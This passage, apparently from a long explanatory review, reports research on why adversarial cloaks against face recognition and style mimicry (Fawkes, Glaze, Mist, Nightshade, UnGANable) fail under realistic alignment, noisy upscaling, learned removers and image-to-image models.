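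New recognisers remain a problem for face cloaks because a cloak may not have been designed to defeat them. The developers of Fawkes could have added MagFace and CLIP to their surrogate models, and Radiya-Dixit's team accept that somebody could build a cloak that defeats all seven recognisers in the table. But that cloak would not protect the pictures already in a company's files.

A company also doesn't have to give up its best recogniser to get this resistance. MagFace alone correctly identified 96.6% of uncloaked faces, slightly more than the CLIP version. The team built a system that runs MagFace first and uses the more resistant recogniser only when MagFace finds no close match, which happened for less than 2% of uncloaked pictures. This system was at least as accurate as MagFace and still recognised most people who used cloaks.

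### One readable picture is enough

People who used the first version of Fawkes may not regain protection by switching to the second, Fawkes 1.0. The team tested this on Celeb1M, which had a 100% error rate against Fawkes 1.0 alone. When half of a user's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, the error rate fell to 6%. Celeb1M can recognize faces despite the old cloak, so those pictures act like clean ones under the closest-match rule.

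Pictures that were never cloaked have the same effect. In another test, one uncloaked picture among a user's cloaked ones was enough to break the protection. Shan's team had found a slower decline with their trained classifier, where protection dropped below 39% once more than 15% of the user's pictures were uncloaked. Both results mean that friends who post uncloaked photographs of a user can weaken that user's protection.

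Shan's team suggested opening a second account under another name and posting pictures there whose embeddings resemble those of the user's own clean pictures. The recogniser then learns two names for similar faces. In their test, if the user knew which network the attacker had, this kept protection above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's original pictures were clean. When the user had to allow for four possible networks, average protection was above 65%.

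*FoggySight* (2021) proposed that many people work together to upload altered photographs, so that pictures of others crowd out a person's unaltered ones in search results. Radiya-Dixit's team don't think such schemes can help people who already have unaltered pictures online.

### A step that later tests left out

FaceScrub supplies its faces already aligned, so the 2021 experiments didn't test whether cloaks survive alignment. Most later tests have a more serious flaw, because they gave the recognition model faces that were never aligned. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how the developers of thirteen face cloaks from 2021 to 2026 had measured protection, reading the evaluation code wherever it was public. Fawkes and LowKey weren't among the thirteen. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, aligned the face first. The others shrank the whole photograph to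 the network's input size or cut out a box around the face, which real systems don't do.

To find out how much this matters, they fed the same cloaked files to the same recognisers in both ways. They concentrated on two methods. MI-FGSM, from 2018, is a general method for making adversarial examples that spreads the change evenly over the photograph. SSM-Attack is the team's own cloak, which learns where to place the allowed change. They measured protection as the share of cloaked photographs that no longer match the person's own clean photograph.

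| Method and recognisers | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, cloak computed through alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM, four standard recognisers | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| MI-FGSM, three newer ones | 40.9% | 1.9% | 47.3% |
| SSM-Attack, four standard recognisers | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |
| SSM-Attack, three newer ones | 75.5% | 35.1% | 83.9% |

On the standard recognisers, MI-FGSM lost 56% of its measured protection and SSM-Attack lost 7%. On the newer recognisers, which neither method had used as surrogates, MI-FGSM lost 90% to 98% and SSM-Attack lost 20% to 69%, depending on the recogniser.

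Alignment weakens the cloak mainly by changing the face's scale and position. It also cuts off part of the cloak, but that accounts for little of the loss. In the aligned version, the face is 1.28 times as large as in the shrunken photograph, so the network samples the cloak at different points. MI-FGSM produces a fine pattern whose protection depends on exactly where those points fall. Moving them by half a pixel of the network's small input picture reduced MI-FGSM's protection by 55.5 percentage points on one recogniser. SSM-Attack held up better because its change is smoother and concentrated on the face.

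Because the cause is a mismatch, the protector can partly repair it by computing the cloak through the alignment step, as LowKey had already done in 2021. On the standard recognisers, both methods then gave more protection than they had appeared to in the original, flawed test (last column of the table). On the newer ones, MI-FGSM's protection recovered from almost nothing to 47.3%.

So a good part of the collapse reflects flawed measurement, because the recognisers stayed the same and only their input changed. Weak transfer is a separate problem, since the corrected MI-FGSM still protected far fewer photographs on the newer recognisers than on the standard ones. The three newer recognisers are only relatively new, as they were trained on face collections that researchers described in 2021 and 2022.

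The usual test can also underrate a good cloak. TIP-IM, designed for aligned faces, scored 17.8% with whole photographs and 42.9% with aligned ones. In a comparison of four methods, it came last by a wide margin in the usual test but scored in the same range as the others in the realistic one. Published rankings of face cloaks may therefore be wrong as well as too optimistic.

Then there is the threshold. Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four values, which go back to at least 2021 and should let about 1% of pairs of strangers match. With whole photographs they let through 2.3% to 5.4%, because pictures of different people look more alike to a recogniser when it also sees the background. A threshold that is too low makes it harder for a cloak to prevent a match with the user, but easier to produce one with a decoy. Many papers report the decoy figure. When Parlayıcı's team reran two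 such cloaks, AMT-GAN and DiffAM, and corrected the threshold, success fell from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. (DiffAM's own paper reports about 76%, which the team could not reproduce.)

The 56% figure comes from a basic method that no one offers as a privacy tool, and it drops to 36% if the surrogates prepare their input differently. For AMT-GAN and DiffAM, alignment caused no clear loss of decoy matches once the thresholds were right. AMT-GAN's rate barely changed, and DiffAM's rose by about 8 percentage points. The re-evaluation also tests only matching, in which an already trained recogniser compares a cloaked photograph with a clean one. The results therefore don't show whether Fawkes would still mislead a classifier that a company trains on cloaked pictures.

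### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

Commercial services are a useful check because neither the protector nor the researcher can choose how they prepare a photograph. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the realistic test, which uses aligned faces, predicted the services' behaviour much better than the usual laboratory test. For MI-FGSM, the usual test gave 72% protection and the realistic test 13.0%, while protection on Face++ was 13.1%. On Amazon's service, two results of 100% and 72% in the usual test fell to 18% and 8%. Including alignment when computing the cloaks also increased protection on Face++, by 27 percentage points for one method and 43 for the other.

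In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three existing cloaks on Amazon's face recognition service and Face++: Fawkes at its middle setting; AMT-GAN, which adds make-up to the face; and OPOM, which gives each user one reusable pattern. AMT-GAN worked best and OPOM worst, but most cloaked faces still scored high enough to count as a match. Example pictures from four other cloaks also all matched on Face++.

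The 2025 team blame the decline on updates to the services, since the original papers had reported success. That may well be right, but they had no old version of a service to test. The Fawkes tests also differ a lot. Shan's team put cloaked photographs on file and asked the service to identify new ones. In the 2025 test, the service compared a face before and after cloaking, and two versions of the same photograph share pose and lighting, which should make them easier to match. The 2025 team were also proposing a rival method. Their results show that these cloaks offer little protection on current services in a direct comparison, but not how much of the decline came from updates.

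In a different test, Fawkes gave some protection against three recognisers but almost none against a fourth. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, rebuilt faces from the embeddings of cloaked photographs, as someone might do with leaked data. One recogniser matched 97% of the rebuilt faces to the right person, almost as many as without cloaks. The other three matched 19% to 47%, compared with 66% to 94% for faces rebuilt from clean photographs.

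### What newer cloaks have improved

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Protego* that a face search can match one cloaked picture of a person to another, a weakness that earlier tests had missed. Someone who uses a face search engine such as PimEyes may well take the query picture from the victim's own profile, so the query may be cloaked too. Earlier cloaks move all of a person's pictures to much the same region of the embedding space, so a cloaked query lies far from the person's clean pictures but close to their other cloaked ones.

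Protego is designed to scatter a person's pictures instead. The team tested it with 20 celebrities in a database of about 41,000 pictures. For a person with 20 stored pictures, for example, they measured the share of the top 20 results that showed that person. The average share was 71.7% without cloaks. It fell to about 1% or less when only the query or only the stored pictures were cloaked, and to 18.1% when both were. Existing cloaks also did well when only one side was cloaked, but failed when both were.

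These results are good, but the test was fairly easy. The recogniser was not one of Protego's surrogates, but several of them were very similar to it, including two with the same network and training method but different training pictures. The 2026 re-evaluation, which covered Protego and twelve other methods, also found that Protego's tests cropped the face without aligning it. It is unknown how the 18.1% would change with proper alignment and a recogniser less similar to the surrogates.

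FaceCloak, the 2026 tool that needs only one photograph of a person, has a similar limitation. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* reports that a recogniser's closest match was someone else for 81% to 88% of cloaked pictures on average, depending on the surrogate and the set of faces. When the right person appearing anywhere in the top five matches counted as a failure, protection fell to between 75% and 83%. The paper covers ten recognisers, more than usual, but four are the standard ones from 2016 to 2019 that Parlayıcı's team used, and none is MagFace or based on CLIP.

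*Flux-Guard* (2026) reports consistently high scores on the commercial services Face++ and Aliyun, but these scores measure how closely a cloaked face resembles a chosen decoy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that a picture can resemble both the decoy and the person pictured, so an attacker who looks at the two best matches may find both. For the woman with the portrait, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a search for her face would fail.

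Wang and Zhang's team propose abandoning faint perturbations for faces. Their tool, PerceptFace, generates a slightly different face that recognisers should identify as another person, while hair, clothes and setting help friends tell who it is. Because the original features are gone, a better recogniser should mostly identify the wrong person more reliably. The drawback is that the user has to post a portrait that no longer shows quite their own face.

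## How were the cloaks on artworks broken?

Cloaks on artworks failed even against the image generator they were designed for, whereas face cloaks mostly failed against recognisers their developers hadn't planned for. In the main tests on artworks, the attacker kept the same generator and changed only how they trained it or how they cleaned the pictures beforehand.

### What each tool targets

Besides the encoder, the open image generators people use for style mimicry contain a denoiser, which predicts the noise, and a decoder, which turns a compressed version of an image back into a picture. A cloak can target the encoder or the denoiser.

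Glaze, which a University of Chicago team first released in March 2023, targets the encoder. It measures how far the artist's style lies from 50 candidate styles, then picks a decoy at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*). A closer style would protect too little and a more distant one would make the change too visible, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025). A separate model redraws the artwork in the decoy style, and Glaze looks for a barely visible change to the original that makes its compressed version, the encoder's output, resemble that of the redrawn picture. The denoiser receives only the compressed version, so a model fine-tuned on the cloaked pictures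 should learn the decoy style under the artist's name.

Mist, also from 2023, targets the encoder too, but it shifts every picture's encoding towards that of the same unrelated image. A second mode targets the denoiser. Hönig's team couldn't get robust protection from that mode, so they report results for the encoder version.

Anti-DreamBooth was meant to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person, but it also works on styles. It alters pictures to make the denoiser's predictions as wrong as possible. Fine-tuning reduces this same error, so a cloak computed on the original model soon stops working. Anti-DreamBooth therefore alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate model a little on the artist's pictures and adjusting the cloak to raise the error again, so that the cloak allows for some of the later fine-tuning.

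Nightshade, which the Glaze team published in 2024, instead targets companies that train large models on scraped pictures and captions. It teaches those models wrong links between words and images. For example, it changes a picture of a dog so that the encoder represents it like a cat, while people still see a dog and the caption still reads "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. Martin and colleagues explain that even tens of such pictures can have a significant effect, because training collections contain relatively few pictures of many concepts. The damage also spreads to related words such as "wolf" and "puppy".

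### IMPRESS and the Glaze team's objections

Bochuan Cao and colleagues published IMPRESS, the first removal method designed for these cloaks, in 2023. They had noticed that a cloaked picture changes more than a clean one when it goes through the encoder and back out through the decoder. This makes sense for Glaze, since the encoder places the picture near another style and the decoder then rebuilds something closer to that style. IMPRESS looks for a small correction c that makes the picture survive the round trip:

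minimise over c: distance( y + c, A(y + c) ), subject to a limit on c

Here y is the cloaked picture and A is encoding followed by decoding. The method assumes that a picture that A leaves unchanged has also returned to its original place in the encoder's representation. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the attacker doesn't have the original to compare with.

The Glaze team ran Cao's code and replied within months. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that the original tests had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh. Generators can already imitate these styles, so an attacker may get a good imitation whatever the model learns from the cloaked pictures. When the team tried IMPRESS on two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did poorly on two historical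 painters whose work has smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. The team argues that a smooth surface has to be recovered very precisely because any leftover pattern shows.

They also found that IMPRESS blurs clean pictures and removes their texture. This matters to an attacker who runs it on every picture because they can't tell which ones are cloaked.

The Glaze team also object to the automatic score that IMPRESS relied on, a genre test they had used in their own 2023 paper. A very bad cubist painting still counts as cubist, so the test can record a successful imitation when no one would want the picture. The team say they dropped it with version 1.1 in October 2023. The error probably didn't make their earlier results look better, because counting bad imitations as successful makes a cloak look weaker than it is.

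The reply shows example pictures from four artists but gives no figures for how people judged them. It compares imitations of clean art with imitations of art that was cloaked and then treated with IMPRESS, but leaves out imitations of art that was only cloaked. The comparison therefore shows that IMPRESS didn't restore full quality, but not how much of the protection it removed.

### A direct comparison with uncloaked art

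Hönig's team tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on 18 pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which all three tools were supposed to protect against. Glaze ran at its strongest setting, and the other two could change each color value in a pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The team fine-tuned the generator on the cloaked pictures as they were, then again after each of four attempts to remove the cloak:

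- Random noise added to the pictures.
- Noise followed by removal with a general-purpose image generator, the purification method described earlier.
- "Noisy upscaling", which adds noise and then runs a model that enlarges pictures and fills in detail.
- IMPRESS++, a more complicated version of IMPRESS with extra cleaning steps.

Noisy upscaling is a small variation on a test the Glaze developers had already run, in which they compressed cloaked pictures before enlarging them and found that the cloak survived. Hönig's team noticed that the enlarging model magnified the flaws left by compression. The model was good at removing noise, though, because it had been trained on noisy pictures. When the team added noise instead of compressing the pictures, the model removed both the noise and the cloak. Neither step removes the cloak alone, because noise only covers it and enlarging mostly preserves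 it.

Each fine-tuned model then drew ten subjects in the artist's style. Five raters per comparison saw one of these pictures beside a picture of the same subject from a model trained on the artist's uncloaked work. They chose the one with the higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. The score is

success rate = votes for the picture based on cloaked art / all votes

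Each artist contributes 50 votes per question, and the success rate is the share of votes for the imitation of cloaked art. It is 0% if the cloak works perfectly, because raters always prefer the other picture, and 50% if removing the cloak works perfectly, because they have no reason to prefer either. A rate of 40% is therefore close to the result of perfect removal and doesn't mean that 60% of the imitations failed.

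The score also accounts for how well the generator can imitate an artist. It imitated some styles badly even from uncloaked art. The Glaze team's study had asked whether each imitation succeeded, so the failures it attributed to the cloak could include some that would have happened without it. However, a relative score of 50% can also mean that both imitations are equally bad.

### What the raters preferred

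This table shows the average success rate over all ten artists and both questions:

| What the attacker did | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 26.5% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Random noise | 32.5% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Removal with a general image generator | 34.8% | 36.6% | 28.8% |
| IMPRESS++ | 31.6% | 34.5% | 30.4% |
| Noisy upscaling | 40.5% | 43.5% | 44.5% |

Noisy upscaling was the best single method against all three tools, and the median artist's success rate was above 40% for each. The cloaks, especially those from Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, had a clear effect when the attacker did not try to remove them.

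The Glaze team's doubts about IMPRESS are fairly well supported here. IMPRESS++ improved picture quality, but on the style question it did slightly worse against Glaze than leaving the cloak in place (27.8% versus 30.8%). Hönig and colleagues still consider the main idea behind IMPRESS sound.

Glaze's result without any attempt to remove the cloak is more surprising. In its developers' tests, imitations of cloaked art succeeded in 6% of cases and imitations of uncloaked art failed in 4%. A rater comparing the two should prefer the imitation of cloaked art only if it succeeded or the other failed, which should happen at most 10% of the time. Hönig's team reported that raters preferred it 30% of the time. Their detailed results show 30.8% for style and 22.2% for quality, so the 30% figure fits only the style votes, but both are more than twice the expected maximum.

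Much of the gap probably comes from the software used for fine-tuning. Hönig's team chose a standard public program and tuned it to imitate uncloaked art well, without trying to get around any cloak. The code they received from the Glaze developers used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1, and it produced much worse imitations even of uncloaked art. A cloak looks more effective when it is tested against a program that imitates art poorly, and artists can't control which program an attacker uses.

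Hönig's team also scored a "best-of-4" attacker who tries all four methods and keeps the result that raters like most. The averages were 54% to 58%. The team's conclusion that this beats imitation of uncloaked art overstates the result, because the attacker gets four attempts against one and the raters' votes decide which attempt counts. If every rater had tossed a coin, the best of four sets of five votes would average about 72%, so a score of 50% no longer means the two are equal. The figures for noisy upscaling alone are better evidence.

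### Could careless raters explain the result?

The raters were paid online workers. The Glaze team had warned in their reply to IMPRESS that such workers often can't judge whether a style has been copied. Hönig's team would have preferred artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in protective tools. A few looked at imitations of their own work and agreed that the methods were effective.

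Careless raters are a problem in this study because their random votes move the score towards 50%, which counts in the attacker's favour. The team's pilot study produced answers barely better than chance, and they added several checks on the raters before running the main study.

The results let us estimate how much random votes could matter. When nobody tried to remove Mist, only 9% of the quality votes went to the imitation of cloaked art. Half of any random votes would have gone to that imitation, so at most about 18% of all votes were random. After noisy upscaling, the quality score was 42.8%. If 18% of those votes were also random, they account for 9 points, and the other 33.8 points came from the remaining 82% of votes. Careful raters then chose the imitation of cloaked art 33.8 / 82 = 41% of the time, which hardly changes the finding.

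This accounts for carelessness but not for lack of expertise, since professional artists might notice differences that these raters missed. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary people also buy art, so an imitation that convinces them can take customers away from an artist.

### Living artists and famous ones

The objection about famous painters doesn't seem to apply to noisy upscaling. Across the three tools, its success rate was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, whose styles Stable Diffusion couldn't imitate without fine-tuning.

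For Glaze, at least, the results differ between artists. Before any attempt to remove the cloaks, the average success rate was 32% for historical artists and 21% for contemporary ones. Glaze therefore protected contemporary artists, the people it was made for, better than the overall figures suggest, which fits its developers' warning about styles that generators already know. Noisy upscaling raised the rates to 43% for historical artists and 38% for contemporary ones. The remaining gap comes almost entirely from one contemporary artist, whose rate was 21%, while the other four averaged 42%.

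That artist's style was also hard to imitate from uncloaked work, so the low score doesn't show that the cloak worked. In cases where all five raters had rejected the upscaled version, the team often found two clear pictures, neither much like the artist's work. At the high end, the success rate against Glaze for another contemporary artist was 56%.

Hönig and colleagues point out that these tools give illustrators no way to check whether the protection on their work can be removed, and that an attacker can target the artists for whom removal works.

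### What Glaze 2.0 and 2.1 changed

Glaze 2.0 came out in April 2024, after the user study had ended. According to Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024), it was significantly more robust against several versions of Stable Diffusion, especially for smooth art such as anime and cartoons, and its changes to the images were less noticeable. CG Channel's *The Glaze Project releases anti-AI ‘style cloaking’ tool Glaze 2.0* reports that it was also about 50% faster on most computers and over five times as fast on recent Macs. Speed matters because an artist may have hundreds of pictures to process. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, told VentureBeat that processing time had fallen from four minutes per picture to two on some older graphics cards.

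Hönig's team tested Glaze 2.0 on one cartoon-style artist. They found the changes more visible than before at the strongest setting, and noisy upscaling still gave almost perfect imitations. A new version of Mist did no better. The team judged these results by eye and on a single artist, so they are much weaker evidence than the main study. The artist also uses flat colours, and Glaze protects that kind of art least well.

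Hönig's team shared their findings with the developers before publishing them in June 2024. The Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant impact on version 1 and some impact on version 2.0, but argued that it also lowers the picture's quality. The added noise makes the enlarging model replace many of the picture's pixels with guesses, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the brushwork or texture that the attacker wants to copy. The developers found the most damage in faces, textured art and high-contrast pictures, and little in flat, smooth styles.

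This is plausible and would explain some of the variation between artists. But the developers based their first tests on their own version of the method. They later added results from Hönig's code and acknowledged that it produced better pictures. The user study also included textured painters. For one of them, Edvard Munch, the success rate against Glaze rose only from 39% with no removal to 43% with noisy upscaling. For Edward Hopper, who painted smoother surfaces, it rose from 32% to 47%. Two painters are too few to settle the matter, but the difference is in the direction the developers describe.

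Glaze 2.1, released the same month, includes what its developers call short-term adjustments to resist noisy upscaling. They say it protects better than earlier versions, though the effect varies a lot between styles. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and nobody has repeated the user study on this version. The developers also expect artists to cloak their pictures again after each update, which helps protect new posts but not copies an attacker already has.

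The Glaze Project itself tells users that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future method could expose pictures that are safe today. Its claim that adding noise doesn't break Glaze was also roughly right, since noise alone raised the success rate by only 6 percentage points in Hönig's study. The protection failed when noise was combined with upscaling.

By September 2024, *GLEAN* (2024) had already trained a network on the output of the new version, Glaze 2.1, to remove the cloak. It reports promising results.

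### Learning the cloak from the tool itself

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) extended the same approach in *LightShed*. They ran public cloaking tools on many pictures to get clean and cloaked versions of each one. They then trained a network to identify the changes a tool had made to a picture.

Martin and colleagues describe the network as an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. Most autoencoders learn to rebuild the picture. This one learns to ignore the picture and rebuild only the cloak. For a clean picture, its output should be almost blank. For a cloaked one, it should show a pattern. The system measures how much variation the output contains, using a quantity called entropy, and flags the picture as cloaked if the value is high enough. It then subtracts the estimated cloak:

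cleaned picture = cloaked picture − estimated cloak

Purification with noise replaces parts of the picture with guesses, which can cause the loss of texture that the Glaze developers emphasise. Subtracting an estimate of the cloak avoids this loss in principle. The result depends on how accurate the estimate is, because any error stays in the cleaned picture.

The Glaze developers thought their tool would resist this kind of analysis because the cloak is different for each artwork. They also kept the code secret to hinder adaptive attackers. But LightShed needs only pictures that have been through the tool, not the code. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the cloak looks different from image to image, "but it's still the same process that is applied". The same weakness made face cloaks easy to detect in 2021.

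In Foerster's tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. The team also report that it effectively removes Nightshade's changes, works against Glaze and other tools, and can recognise several kinds of cloak with one trained model.

Detection may be enough to defeat Nightshade. A company that wants to avoid learning wrong links between words and images can throw away every flagged picture and train on the rest. Artists might not mind, since many of them wanted their work left out anyway. With Glaze, an attacker who wants to copy one illustrator needs that illustrator's pictures and can't discard them, so how well the cloak can be removed matters much more.

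The two tools had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge, where Foerster works. Her team say they want to encourage better protection, and they share the LightShed code only with researchers who ask for it. That slows casual attackers, but anyone able to train such a network can produce the training images with the public tools. Shan and colleagues have since released Glaze 2.2, but the only change they announced was support for newer graphics cards.

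### Why the pattern is so easy to learn

In December 2025, Martin and colleagues studied what the cloaks have in common. They applied Glaze, Nightshade, and Nightshade followed by Glaze to nine artworks and examined how LightShed's network responded to each version. The network still grouped pictures mainly by what they showed, so the cloaks had changed its representations of them only a little. But within each group, the cloaked versions formed their own clusters. The same few channels in the network responded strongly to cloaked pictures across different images and styles.

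In a second set of 42 pictures, the changes followed each picture's edges and shading rather than being spread evenly like random noise. This helps to hide them from people, because fine variation is harder to see along an edge than on a plain surface. It also makes them predictable, because a network can use the edges to estimate where the cloak is.

The paper gives detection rates of 50% for Glaze, 93.8% for Nightshade and 100% for both together, but the 50% is probably a poor guide to how often LightShed misses ordinary Glaze pictures. Nine artworks can't produce a rate of exactly 50%. The figures match a different experiment in the same paper, in which the team took the change made by each tool, applied it through various masks and at various strengths, and added it to a single picture. This gave 48 variants per tool, many of them much fainter than a real cloak, and 93.8% is 45 out of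 48. The 100% figure does suggest that using one tool on top of the other makes a picture easier to detect.

The same experiment shows two possible limits of LightShed. It flagged 77% of the variants that contained only ordinary random noise and no cloak, so it may raise false alarms on grainy photographs or pictures with a noisy texture, even though it raised none in Foerster's tests. It also flagged only 42% of the variants with somewhat coarser noise and none of those with the coarsest, which Martin's team attribute to its training on Glaze and Nightshade. A new cloak with a very different pattern might also escape detection until somebody trained the network on examples of it.

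### Which breaks needed newer technology?

Hönig and colleagues say that their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the cloaks came out. Sorting the breaks by what they required shows that this is true of the most important one but not of all of them:

| Break | What it required | Possible when Glaze came out in March 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A different fine-tuning program | Standard public software | Yes |
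| IMPRESS | The generator's own encoder and decoder | Yes |
| Noisy upscaling | A public upscaling model from 2022 | Yes |
| Removal with a general image generator, as Hönig's team did it | Stable Diffusion XL, from July 2023 | No |
| GLEAN and LightShed | Many pictures processed by the cloaking tool | Soon afterwards |
| A more robust encoder | A new way of training encoders, from 2025 | No |

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) introduced the encoder in the last row, which was designed to react less to small changes in a picture. It could encode and accurately rebuild pictures cloaked with PhotoGuard, Mist or Glaze, which Stable Diffusion's usual encoder reproduces poorly. The paper also reports that the new encoder made a generator more robust to Nightshade, in a separate test that involved fine-tuning on 10,000 pictures with different shares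 of poisoned ones. An attacker who used such an encoder wouldn't have to clean the pictures or even know that they were cloaked. This is the clearest case in the table of an oblivious attacker benefiting from progress in AI.

Progress in image generators also made removal somewhat more effective. Mist's developers had found that their cloak survived purification with an older, low-resolution model, but Hönig's team got significantly better results from the same kind of purification with Stable Diffusion XL. That method still worked less well against all three tools than noisy upscaling, which used an older model.

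The cloaks on artworks failed mainly because attackers could choose among methods that were already available and the developers had tested too few of them, not because technology had moved on. The developers could have found the weakness to noisy upscaling before release by changing one step in a test they had already run. They could also have trained a remover on their own tool's output, as Foerster's team later did. Only the attacks that relied on newer models were impossible to test before release.

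## Do better general-purpose image models make cloaks easier to remove?

The methods that broke cloaks on artworks took some preparation, such as combining noise with an upscaling model or training a network on a cloaking tool's output. Pleimling and colleagues report that attackers can now skip this preparation. They gave ordinary image models a protected picture and a short written instruction, and the models returned a copy in which the protection often no longer worked. The researchers also conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protection, so the problem should grow as models improve. They have fairly strong evidence that ordinary models can remove cloaks, but the effect of model quality is harder to establish because the models they compared differ in many other ways.

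### Why rebuilding a picture can remove a cloak

Image-to-image models, which turn one picture into another, mostly generate a new picture rather than edit the original pixels, and this can remove the cloak.

The open models first compress the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, turns the roughly 786,000 numbers of a 512 by 512 picture into about 16,000. Its encoder has to keep the information that most affects how the picture looks, which usually doesn't include a faint pattern. The model then adds noise to the compressed version and removes it, as in purification, filling in the detail the noise covered with whatever is most likely given its training. Because it was trained on huge collections of mostly clean pictures, the most likely detail for a cheek is ordinary skin. The instruction can push the result further towards a clean picture.

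None of this guarantees removal. The encoder doesn't discard a cloak that was computed on it. The cloak gets lost mainly when the attacker's model differs from the surrogate.

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues point out in *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) that a cloak's failure to transfer between models does more harm with image generators than with face recognition. If a face cloak fails to mislead one recogniser, it is still in the file and may mislead another. But an image generator that isn't misled can produce a clean copy of the picture, which the attacker can then use with any model, including the one the cloak was made for.

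### What Pleimling's team tested

The study tests six kinds of protection in eight case studies. UnGANable, which protects faces from manipulation, and Mist are the only cloaks among the six. The others are watermarks or tracing marks, and the same approach weakened them to very different degrees.

The team used four open models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) to FLUX.1 (2024), and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o (2025). In the main tests, they trained none of these models on protected pictures. They tried eight wordings of the instruction and reported the best one for each case study, so an attacker who can't check the results might do somewhat worse. Because GPT-4o costs money per picture, they often used it only on pictures whose protection the open models had failed to remove.

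### Recovering faces protected by UnGANable

UnGANable is a cloak against manipulation with generative adversarial networks, or GANs, the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN builds a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. To alter a photograph x, the manipulator first searches for the code z from which the generator G rebuilds it:

minimise over z: distance( G(z), x )

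This step is called inversion. The manipulator then shifts the code in a direction that adds glasses or changes the hair, for example, and the generator produces the altered face. *UnGANable* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) aims to disrupt inversion because someone who already has the right code can edit the face freely.

They built several versions of the cloak. The one Pleimling's team tested works without knowing which generator the manipulator uses. Like LowKey, it uses no decoy and moves the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original's. The embedding here comes from a standard image-recognition network.

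Li and colleagues measure protection by the matching rate, the share of rebuilt faces that a recogniser still matches to the same person. With a perturbation budget of about 13 steps out of 255, the matching rate was 7% for real photographs and 47% for faces that the GAN itself had generated, which are easier to invert.

Pleimling and colleagues started with 500 generated faces and dropped those that UnGANable had failed to protect, so the matching rate without removal is 0%. The table gives the rate after each treatment at three budgets, which are measured on a scale where the full range of brightness is 1. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a common measure of its size.

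| Treatment | Year | Parameters | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.06 | Budget 0.07 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Smoothing | – | – | 57% | 63% | 57% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 0.9 billion | 65% | 63% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 6.6 billion | 72% | 64% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 2 billion | 75% | 78% | 71% |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | 12 billion | 76% | 76% | 72% |

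Smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, is far older than any image generator. Yet it recovered 63% of the faces at the middle budget, the same share as Stable Diffusion 1.5, so most of UnGANable's failure is not due to progress in AI. Li's team had also tried smoothing and called it slightly effective.

The two models from 2024 did better than the two older ones at every budget, and beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 11 to 18 percentage points. This is the study's best evidence that newer models remove cloaks better. Training a model on cloaked faces helped less than choosing a better model. When the team trained Stable Diffusion XL on pairs of clean and cloaked faces, its rate at the middle budget rose from 64% to 70%, but Stable Diffusion 3 had a higher rate without such training.

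But there are several reasons to be careful with the comparison:

- The wording of the instruction mattered about as much as the model. At the middle budget, Stable Diffusion 3 recovered between 63% and 78% of the faces depending on the wording, with an average of 69%. With its worst wording, it was level with Stable Diffusion 1.5.
- The faces were small, so the team enlarged them with a separate upscaling model before giving them to any of the four. Some of the recovery may be due to that step, which also removed cloaks in the tests on artworks.
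- Size doesn't explain the order. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has less than a third of the parameters of Stable Diffusion XL, and FLUX.1, with six times as many as Stable Diffusion 3, did no better than it overall.

GPT-4o added very little. The percentages at the middle budget fit a set of 234 faces, of which Stable Diffusion 3 recovered 182. The team gave GPT-4o the remaining 52, and it recovered two more, raising the total to 78.6%. These 52 were the hardest cases, and nobody measured how GPT-4o does on the whole set. Its pictures also scored higher for face quality than the originals, which suggests that it partly redraws faces and may not preserve the person's identity.

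Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 may have done better in the table than the two older models because they damage the face less. A face counts as recovered only if the cloak loses its effect and the person stays recognisable, and the newer models' pictures were closer to the originals. These models also keep about 65,000 numbers per picture after compression, four times as many as the older ones, so they should have done worse if compression were the main thing that removed cloaks. An attacker won't care why they did better, but the reason matters for predicting the trend, because gains from preserving the face must stop once it is preserved perfectly.

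### Mist, and the comparison with specialised methods

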